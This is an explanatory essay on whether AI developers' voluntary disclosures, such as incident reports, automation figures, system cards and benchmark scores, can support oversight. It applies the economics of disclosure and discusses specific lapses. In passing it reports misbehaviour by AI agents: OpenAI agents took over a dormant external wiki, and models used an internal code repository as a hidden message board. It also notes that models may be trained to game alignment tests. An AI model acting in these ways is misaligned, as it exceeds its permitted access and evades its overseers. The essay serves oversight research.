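# Voluntary Disclosure by AI Developers as a Basis for Oversight

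## The dispute over self-reported figures

Companies that develop AI publish test scores, safety reports, accounts of accidents, and estimates of how much of their research AI systems now carry out. Most of this is voluntary disclosure, meaning information that a company publishes or hands over without a legal duty to do so. Under mandatory disclosure, the law requires a company to report, and someone else sets the content or form. The difference matters most for frontier AI developers, or "labs", the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governments are deciding how to oversee the labs, which are the only source of figures on several important questions. Critics doubt that oversight can rest on such figures. Defenders answer that even a flawed published measure gives lawmakers and outside experts a starting point.

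Two releases in the same week of September 2026 brought the dispute into the open. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of its models behaving in ways it had not intended. The next day Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which it said that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Scripps News compared the two and noted that Anthropic had measured automation while OpenAI had described failures. Readers could not use these releases to compare the companies on either subject.

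The timing gave the figures political weight. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. That same week, California's governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations, and two members of Congress proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for developers who broke a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence.

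### What only a lab can see

Outsiders can test a model only once the lab has released it, and labs use their strongest models internally before selling them, if they sell them at all. Leaving out these internal models can change whether progress appears to be accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on later evidence about Anthropic, thezvi observed that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace of progress had stayed the same, apart from one jump. That argument failed once the chart included the internal models.

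It is just as hard for outsiders to see what a lab does with its models. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems, happens on company servers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do but nothing about how much they speed up AI development, and that evidence of the speedup has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent researchers agree. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes outside knowledge of the subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

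Outsiders also cannot see how a model was trained, which limits how far they can trust the published results. Labs report scores on alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer intends. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that an outsider can hardly tell whether a good score reflects a well-behaved model or training that taught the model to do well on such tests.

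Incident logs are a partial exception, because some incidents affect other people's computers, where outsiders can notice them. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*, Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials had known and had chosen not to disclose it; the company later said that the activity was not a security incident. But no third party was in a position to notice when models used OpenAI's internal software repository as a message board, one of the six cases of 16 September.

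### The objection

Critics object to lab-chosen measurements, figures for which the company being measured decides the definition, data, timing and presentation. Such a figure can be accurate and still mislead, so critics do not need to accuse any lab of lying. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the conflict of interest in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, saying that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Because the complaint covers several separate choices, a remedy for one may leave the others unaddressed.

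A lab chooses what to measure. A later release, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, shows how much hangs on this. Its author, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a text of N tokens that the model did not train on, where p_i is the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next, the log-perplexity is

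L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

and lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki gave about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, those values correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

OpenAI calculated these figures on its internal codebase. Pachocki explained that he wanted to share the figures his company relies on most, which is a reasonable motive, but outsiders cannot recompute them without the codebase. He also listed several weaknesses of the measure: labs use different test data, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, nobody knows the lowest achievable value, and the measure misses advances made after the initial training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,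 thezvi's review of the release, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. If perplexity had been the only measure published in late 2025, OpenAI's progress would have appeared to have stopped.

Selective disclosure is the practice of publishing some results and withholding others in a way that changes what readers conclude. The usual way to detect it is to ask for the denominator, the full set of tasks, tests, trials or events from which a published figure comes. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its six cases did not reflect how often misalignment occurs, so readers cannot calculate a rate from them. Anthropic did supply a denominator for one of its figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic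 monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents in August, or at least 21,000 that month. The ratio does not show how many decisions the monitor should have blocked.

The lab also decides when to publish. Transformer reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and during those weeks outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI published no system card (also called a model card), which is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The oldest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from October 2025, and OpenAI admitted that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. This practice is not sinister, but a warning that arrives after eleven months is of little use to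 another lab with the same fault in its systems.

The dispute also concerns wording. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had markedly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered an overall figure above two plausible. Both statements can be true, but readers would take two as a ceiling from the public version and as roughly the middle of the range from the private one.

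Finally, a lab can stop publishing its figures. Anthropic conceded this in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), arguing that a legal requirement would keep companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful. This may be the most serious part of the objection. As Pachocki acknowledged, publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of where a company stands, and it probably hurts the company more when the news is bad. A lab therefore has the strongest reason to stop around the time outsiders most need the next figure. A plan to publish regularly, such as the one Anthropic announced in September, does not bind the lab to continue.

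### The reply

Defenders of voluntary disclosure accept much of this criticism. OpenAI called its own earlier disclosures ad hoc, and Anthropic asked for a law. They argue that publication starts a process. A lab that publishes a measure has to define it, others copy or criticise the definition, outside experts check the figure, and in time a legislature can require every lab to report it. These are separate predictions, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

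Before September 2026, a claim that AI did "much" of a lab's research could mean almost anything. Anthropic's index uses a six-step scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, so a sceptic can now question which step a given piece of work belongs on. This is progress if two people with the same records would place the work on the same step.

Published measures quickly draw criticism, which can be quite technical. In its review of the perplexity figures, thezvi reported a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. It also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Both criticisms were possible only because OpenAI had published the curve.

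Anthropic suggested that other labs could publish comparable figures, but Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admitted no standard method exists. Pachocki wrote that measures built around AI replacing human researchers miss something crucial, and he offered perplexity instead. Two labs publishing different measures makes the debate richer, but it still provides no basis for comparing them.

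Outsiders have already found fault with a lab's published reasoning. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before AI takes over all of the research. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in her own name, thinks enthusiasm for such checks is ahead of the science. She argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk, so an auditor has little to cleanly confirm or refute. If she is right, giving auditors access will not be enough to support the defenders' case until there is agreement on what a lab should claim.

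Labs and their critics come closest to agreeing in their hope for eventual legislation. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, both of which leading labs already produced. The company wanted the standards to stay light because evaluation methods go out of date within months. A legislature that writes existing practice into law gets rules that companies can demonstrably meet, but it also lets the companies choose what the law covers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* starts instead with five categories of information that society needs, and calls current disclosure practices minimal.

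Voluntary reports can also hinder regulation, because its opponents can cite them as proof that companies already behave responsibly. In September 2026 those opponents had the President's support. The two camps disagree mainly about whether publication leads to legal duties or replaces them, and only the record of past cases can settle that.

### Who receives the information

Anyone can criticize a public disclosure, but most people learn about it second-hand. Mint, for example, reported that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, and about 12% within the part of that research that AI drives. Scripps News and Ghaffary instead reported that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Their accounts apply the percentages to a larger total and describe a narrower purpose.

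Developers can tell a regulator things that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, and the regulator may have powers to act. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI was working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. But when reports are confidential, the public cannot judge whether the regulator did anything with them.

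In an embedded assessment, an outside organisation examines a developer's models or practices from within the company, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like those it published in September. Such assessors may see far more than the public or a regulator does, but they cannot order the lab to change anything. Their reports may also be redacted before publication.

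### Four tasks of oversight

Oversight consists of four tasks, and a disclosure may support one of them well and be useless for another.

| Task | What an overseer must be able to do | What this requires of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a problem | Notice that something has gone wrong in time to act | Bad results as well as good ones, soon after the event |
| Compare companies | Tell which company does worse than the others | The same definition, period and denominator for all |
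| Trigger a decision | Know beforehand which result calls for which step | A threshold that the company cannot move afterwards |
| Enforce it | Make the company take that step | A duty to report truthfully, and an authority that can punish a breach |

OpenAI's six reports help with detection, since other labs can look for the same behaviour in their own models, but they cannot support a comparison. Other labs could in principle match Anthropic's 26% figure, but Anthropic attached no consequence to a result of 26% or 50%.

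Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below each limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A lab's published figures would then help determine whether it could proceed, so every lab would have a stake in the results. As long as each lab measures itself on its own data, the choice of test text could affect the figure as much as the model does.

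Voluntary disclosure is weakest on enforcement, almost by definition. To address this, Anthropic's 2025 proposal would make it illegal for a lab to lie about its compliance with its own published framework, which would also trigger existing whistleblower protections. A lab could still write an undemanding framework and truthfully report following it without penalty.

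## What economics predicts about voluntary disclosure

In 1981 two economists predicted that all firms would disclose what they know, even if no law required it, because buyers or regulators would assume the worst about any firm that stayed silent. This prediction is called unravelling. If it held for AI, a law forcing labs to publish would add little to a law against lying. Economists have since identified several ways the prediction can fail, and each can be compared with the position of AI developers.

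### The unravelling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether a seller without competitors could mislead buyers by staying silent about quality. His example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may print that number on the box, something vaguer such as "at least three", or nothing. Lying is pointless because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

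To make the steps easy to follow, suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, though the proof does not require this. If no box had a label, buyers would pay for the average, 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 would be underpaid, so they would label their boxes. Buyers would then know that an unlabelled box held at most 50 apples, and would pay for 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples would then add labels, and buyers would pay for only 12.5 apples in an unlabelled box, then 6, then 3, until only the empty boxes had no label.

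Grossman reached the same result in one step. Rational buyers assume the lowest quality that fits what the seller has said. They take "at least six apples" to mean six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. This holds even if buyers have no past experience of the seller and the seller has no competitors. Grossman called this remarkable, because a monopolist selling a new product to one-time customers has the strongest motive to mislead.

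Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derived the result from what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses which data to give a decision-maker. He had regulated firms and their regulators in mind as well as salesmen and customers. A salesman holds N pieces of data about a product of unknown quality θ. He may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Since he could always report everything, he will conceal something only if the buyer's estimate is at least as high as it would be with all the data:

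E[θ | report] ≥ E[θ | all data], for every possible set of data

A buyer who understands the salesman's motives cannot be too optimistic on average, so both sides of the inequality average to the expected quality, E[θ], over all possible data. Since one side is never below the other and their averages are equal, the two sides must be equal in every case. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing information, and the buyer learns everything relevant to the purchase from his report.

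The argument works only if disclosure is free and the audience can verify claims, knows the firm has the information, and draws the right inference from silence. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the individual facts. Grossman excluded statements like a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer specialist, since nobody can check it without knowing what "best" means.

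When all the conditions hold, Grossman saw no role for government in encouraging disclosure. He thought a broad legal duty could do harm, because sellers afraid of lawsuits would publish masses of irrelevant facts and buyers would struggle to find the important ones. But he told readers to treat this policy conclusion with "extreme caution", since the theorem fails once disclosure is costly.

### When the audience cannot tell what the firm knows

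Unlike the apple seller, who everyone knows has counted the apples, a company may never have run the test that would reveal a problem. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

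Take a firm whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With probability p it holds evidence that proves its quality, and otherwise it has nothing to show. A firm with evidence publishes it if quality is above some threshold x and stays silent if quality is below. An audience that meets silence has to weigh two possibilities. The firm may have no evidence, which has probability 1−p and implies an average quality of ½. Or it may be hiding a bad result, which has probability px and implies an average quality of x/2. The average quality of all silent firms is therefore

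[(1−p)·½ + px·(x/2)] / [(1−p) + px]

A firm exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so this average must equal x. Multiplying out gives

(p/2)x² + (1−p)x − (1−p)/2 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is x = s/(1+s), where s = √(1−p). Because quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, x is also the share, among firms that have evidence, that withhold it.

| Probability that a firm has evidence (p) | Share of those firms that withhold it (x) | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding a bad result |
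|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 10% | 90% |

When half of all firms have evidence, the audience values a silent firm at 0.41. Firms hiding a bad result have an average quality of only 0.21, so silence makes them look about twice as good as they are, on average. Firms with no evidence average 0.5, so the audience undervalues them. This happens even though the audience reasons correctly and knows exactly how many silent firms are hiding something, because it cannot tell which ones they are. Even when 99% of firms have evidence, the worst 9% of those firms still gain by withholding it.

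This failure has a partial remedy that does not require anyone to publish results. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, later studied investors who have some chance of finding out whether a firm has received information. The higher that chance, the lower the threshold below which firms stay silent. By the same reasoning, a public record that a lab had run a certain test would pressure the lab to publish the result, even if the record omitted it.

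That model also suggests why firms might resist such a record at first. In it, a firm is sold by sealed bids, and the expected price first falls and then rises as the chance of being informed increases. Owners would therefore lose from an increase while that chance is still low, although the finding may not carry over to settings other than auctions.

### When disclosure has a cost

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that cost alone can stop unravelling. In his model, everyone knows that the manager has the information, but releasing it hurts the firm, for example by helping its competitors. Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a firm of quality q that discloses at cost c is left with q − c. Firms with quality below a threshold x stay silent, and their average quality is x/2. A firm at the threshold does equally well either way, so x − c = x/2, and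 x = 2c.

A cost of 0.1 therefore silences every firm with quality below 0.2, and a cost of 0.25 silences half of all firms. The threshold is twice the cost because each firm that stays silent to avoid the cost raises the average quality of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to slightly better firms. The audience still judges the silent group correctly on average, but it can't tell the mediocre firms in it from the terrible ones, which matters a great deal to a regulator trying to find the worst firms.

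Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls information proprietary if releasing it reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. He explains selective disclosure by considering managers who hold both proprietary and nonproprietary information. His theory also covers how new reporting requirements change what firms volunteer. A legislature that compares a proposed duty with today's voluntary disclosures should therefore not assume that those disclosures will stay the same.

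Disclosure costs and investors' doubt that a manager is informed both lead managers to disclose good news and withhold bad news, but disclosure can respond differently to a change in circumstances depending on which is the cause. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager whose investors have private information of their own. When disclosure is costly, managers disclose more often in a more liquid market, where investors can trade shares more easily. When investors doubt that the manager is informed, greater liquidity can make disclosure rarer. An overseer who misjudges why a company is silent could therefore choose a remedy that makes matters worse.

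More encouragingly, in the same model public information can lead managers to disclose more, though one might expect it to make their own disclosures unnecessary. This gives some theoretical support to paying for independent tests of AI models, but share markets are a distant comparison.

Companies can also offer a guarantee when they cannot cheaply prove a product's quality. Grossman considered a full warranty, which pays the buyer the difference between what the product is worth working and what it is worth after it fails. If a machine is worth $1,000 working and $200 broken, the seller promises to pay $800 if it breaks, and the buyer no longer needs to know how likely a breakdown is. Buyers infer that a seller who offers less is trying to pass off a worse product. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more. An AI developer that kept its test results secret could similarly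 accept liability for harm, but this would work only if victims could trace the harm to the model and the company could afford to pay.

### How people read silence

All these models assume an audience that reasons well. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*) tested this assumption in laboratory experiments with a simple game. A sender with private information decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked the players what they believed.

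Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld, so withholding was largely a sound response to the receivers' lack of scepticism.

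Even if only a small share of the audience is credulous, a fair number of firms with bad results can stay silent. Suppose that quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, disclosure is free, and every firm has evidence of its quality. A share n of the audience takes silence to mean average quality, ½, while everyone else draws the right inference, and each firm cares about the audience's average opinion. Firms then stay silent if their quality is below a threshold x, where x = n/2 + (1−n)x/2, which gives x = n/(1+n). A sixth of firms stay silent if a fifth of the audience is credulous, and a third stay silent if half the audience is.

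The finding about feedback matters for oversight because people can learn to distrust a company's silence only if they later discover what it withheld. A VoxEU column on the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". That costs less than requiring every company to report, but someone has to notice the silence and explain it to everyone else.

Evidence from real markets supports the same conclusion. Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 took effect in 1994, nutrition labels on most American foods were voluntary. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) combined label information for salad dressings with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Under the voluntary system, all low-fat dressings had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, so a shopper who knew this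 could have taken a missing label as a sign that a dressing was higher in fat.

But the fat content of the unlabelled dressings varied widely, and shoppers could not tell them apart by the missing label. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the law required labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the new labels would have given them no reason to stop buying these products. Voluntary disclosure had separated the good products from the rest, but the legal requirement exposed the worst ones, which is more useful for detecting problems.

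### The best of many results

The argument so far assumes that the firm has one fact to reveal or conceal, but a company with many results can publish some of them and look open. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those reported. A buyer who knows N is not fooled, though he learns less than he would from all N pieces. Milgrom mentioned the case in which N is random and nobody can verify it, but did not explore it. Readers of AI test scores often face this case, because they cannot verify how many results the developer has.

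Suppose a lab tests one model ten times. Each score equals the model's true ability plus an independent, normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. A single score is right on average, but the highest of the ten is, on average, about 1.54σ too high. The excess is 0.56σ with two tests, 1.16σ with five, and 2.51σ with a hundred, so most of the gain comes from the first few extra attempts.

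If the true ability is 70% and σ is two percentage points, the best of the ten scores will be about 73%. A lab that publishes only this score can mislead readers without making a false statement, because the model did achieve it. Readers who know that the lab ran ten tests can subtract three points, but other readers can't correct the figure. If the lab published all ten scores, their average would have a standard error of only about 0.6 points, compared with two points for a single test.

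Comparisons between models are distorted most. If two equally good models have the same σ and one company reports its only test while the other reports its best of ten, the second model will seem better by 1.54σ on average. Even if each company runs one test, the one at the top of a ranking has probably had some luck. Milgrom showed the same effect, which economists call the winner's curse, in auctions for oil rights, where the winner tends to be a bidder who has overestimated the value of the oil.

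Real tests of the same model share some of their errors, which makes the excess smaller than in this example. But labs can choose among benchmarks, settings and model versions, and five benchmarks in four settings already give twenty results. The same problem arises when a lab privately tests several chatbot variants and releases one score, or when a drug company leaves its failed trials unpublished. When a lab chooses among different benchmarks, part of the chosen score's advantage may be real, since a model can be better at mathematics than at law. Readers go wrong when they assume the model performs as well in other subjects.

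### Goodhart's law

Choosing which results to report doesn't change the model, but measurement can change the thing measured. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

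Publishing the denominator does not solve this problem. If a lab has trained its model to do well on a known alignment test, all ten scores will be too high. An outsider would need a test that the lab had not seen, or information about how the lab trained the model.

The risk grows with the consequences attached to a figure, which makes it awkward to base a decision on one. A lab close to one of Pachocki's proposed perplexity limits would have good reason to focus on the later stages of training, which the measure largely misses. Its models could become much more capable while the published figure stayed within the limit. The other measurements in his proposal would make this harder.

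A legal duty to report would not remove the incentive either, since Goodhart's law applies to mandatory figures as well as voluntary ones. A figure that nobody acts on may be the most trustworthy, but an overseer can do little with it. Regulators can reduce the problem by changing their tests from time to time, but this makes results harder to compare from year to year.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

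Outsiders can verify some claims, for example by rerunning a published benchmark on a released model if the lab describes its method. But they cannot recompute perplexity on OpenAI's internal code or check how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. The unravelling argument does not apply to those figures, because a lab with good results cannot prove them, so sceptical readers have no reason to believe them.

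Labs can have good reasons not to disclose. Competitors can learn from a detailed figure how far a lab has come, and some safety results could help people misuse a model. Because these concerns are often real, they are also convenient excuses for withholding bad results. An outsider who is told that a result is commercially sensitive cannot tell whether it is also bad.

Whether the audience knows that a lab has information depends on the subject. Leading labs routinely test new models for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can at least notice when a system card is missing. But during the weeks without safety results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they couldn't be sure whether Google had results to disclose, which is the kind of doubt that Dye modelled. For incidents inside a lab, outsiders have no particular reason to think that one took place in a given month, so p is low and silence does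 the lab almost no harm.

There is less direct evidence on whether people draw the right inference when a developer doesn't disclose something. Specialists who follow AI developers closely notice missing reports. Legislators and the public depend more on news coverage, which rarely mentions a report that never appeared. They also get little of the repeated feedback that improved people's inferences in laboratory experiments, since what a developer withholds may never come out.

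Two less obvious assumptions also hold less well for AI. The first is that everyone agrees on which news is good. Grossman's buyers do, because he ranked products by what buyers would pay. A high share of AI-led research, however, may please an investor and alarm a regulator. If a lab does not publish the figure, the investor should suspect that it is low and the regulator that it is high, so they do not share a worst-case interpretation of its silence. The second assumption is that buyers reward quality with a higher price, which is why Grossman's seller discloses. Part of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who are not the lab's customers and so cannot reward safety by paying more.

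Grossman's paper accepted that disclosure laws seem useful when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the countless possible defects of a house. Buyers who know which few facts they need can ask for them. Lawmakers have been closer to the house buyer, but a published measure gives them a specific question to ask, which helps the case for voluntary disclosure. Now that Anthropic has published its 26% figure, they can ask Google for the equivalent. They would learn something from a refusal, although they would still have to work out whether Google had a bad figure, a commercial secret to protect or no figure.

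## Model reports and benchmark scores

Reports on new models have the longest record of any kind of voluntary disclosure by AI companies. Researchers proposed "model cards" in 2019, and the leading labs later wrote the longer system cards that now come with most major releases. In 2023 several labs promised the US government that they would publish such reports, so outsiders can check whether they kept that promise.

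### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made in July 2023. The companies agreed in the sixth to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should cover the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies could hold back findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

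The companies did not agree to a deadline, and the scope was ambiguous. The commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, almost every flagship model since then needs a report. If it meant the day of release, a lab owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than all its competitors' models. The administration changed the wording in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the new version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one.

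Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, so Wang and colleagues did it. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, the last to sign, lowest at 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which are a selling point. The two scorers at first disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers, partly because the commitments were vague.

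A company could score low without breaking a promise, since only the sixth commitment required it to publish anything. High scores were also a poor guide to what companies would do next. OpenAI ranked first and Google third, but within four months each had released a major model without a report.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company had still not published a model card. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming.

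Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April with only a brief section on safety tests. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release. On 28 April, when the public had been using the model for 34 days, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking.

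Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said that this was an "experimental" release to gather feedback, and that the model card would follow when the product was ready. But Google had already offered the model to all of its free users, which is a public release in the ordinary sense. Google also could not easily argue that the model fell outside the scope of the commitments, because it had advertised the model as better than its rivals.

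The stated reason for the White House commitment was that users should understand the known limits of the systems they use. A report that arrives a month late leaves them without that information for a month, however good it is. Google's best defence is that it never promised a date, so it may have kept the commitment on a literal reading.

Critics had a stronger case under a separate pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to explain whether and how governments and other outsiders helped assess their models' risks. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer. The April documents mentioned outside testers without naming them.

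About 60 British parliamentarians signed the campaign group PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. In the background notes, PauseAI claimed that the late report violated only the spirit of the Seoul commitments, but that Google's silence about government testing violated them explicitly. This seems right, at least for the months when Google refused to answer. In August, Google told TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, but only after releasing it to the public.

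The letter's signatories asked Google to make its promises more precise. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and name its testers and the dates of their tests. These changes would have settled most of the argument about Gemini, but they would not have helped outsiders learn about the risks of models that a lab uses internally before releasing them.

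### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for software developers on 14 April 2025. Google had published late, but OpenAI did not intend to publish a system card at all, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", a spokesperson told TechCrunch (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. It released those two models, with a safety report, two days after GPT-4.1.

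Whether OpenAI broke its commitment depends on what "current" meant. OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1 if the word referred to the models of July 2023, which were less capable, but probably not if it referred to the best models available in April 2025. The wording therefore gave OpenAI a better defence than Google, but OpenAI's reading leaves a large gap in reporting because it exempts cheaper, slightly weaker models, which can reach far more people than the best one.

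Kahn and Nolan saw a problem with treating GPT-4.1 as too weak to need a report, because OpenAI had advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. The safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found certain risks below the level at which OpenAI would withhold a release. Readers could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level, and they knew to ask only because OpenAI had published the earlier evaluation.

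In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, researchers had accused the company of lowering its standards, and OpenAI had replied that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it. By then some safety scores were public. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are attempts to get it to ignore its safety rules. GPT-4o-mini and o3 did better. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people.

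Both scores measure how well GPT-4.1 resists jailbreaks. Developers who had built products on the model in April would have wanted to know about the first score, because the second alone would have given them a very different impression.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

These cases concern single releases. A group of academic researchers launched *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an ongoing attempt to measure openness across the industry and encourage developers to share more. Foundation models are large models that companies can adapt to many uses.

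The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and award one point for each satisfactory disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions covered the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered its use and effects. Two researchers scored every answer separately and then settled their disagreements. Each company could then dispute its score or supply more information, and these responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

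A company earns a point for publishing the information, whether it is favorable or not. All questions count equally, so disclosing how much water a training run used counts as much as disclosing the results of a risk evaluation. The total is a fair summary of how much a company publishes, but an overseer worried about dangerous capabilities should look at the individual answers.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest |
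|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from all 14 companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 owed a lot to the new method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) was the first edition to ask companies to write reports. In these reports, each company released new information on about 17 of the 100 questions on average, and every company scored in both years released some. This supports the defenders of voluntary disclosure, since a public ranking and a direct request got companies to publish information they had kept to themselves.

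Scores then fell by 17 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that transparency has deteriorated, but the fall overstates how much individual companies changed. The researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, rewrote or combined others, and added 55 new ones. They made some questions stricter. For example, companies no longer earned a point for a vague description of a model's abilities and had to list the abilities they had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for only the five largest sources of data.

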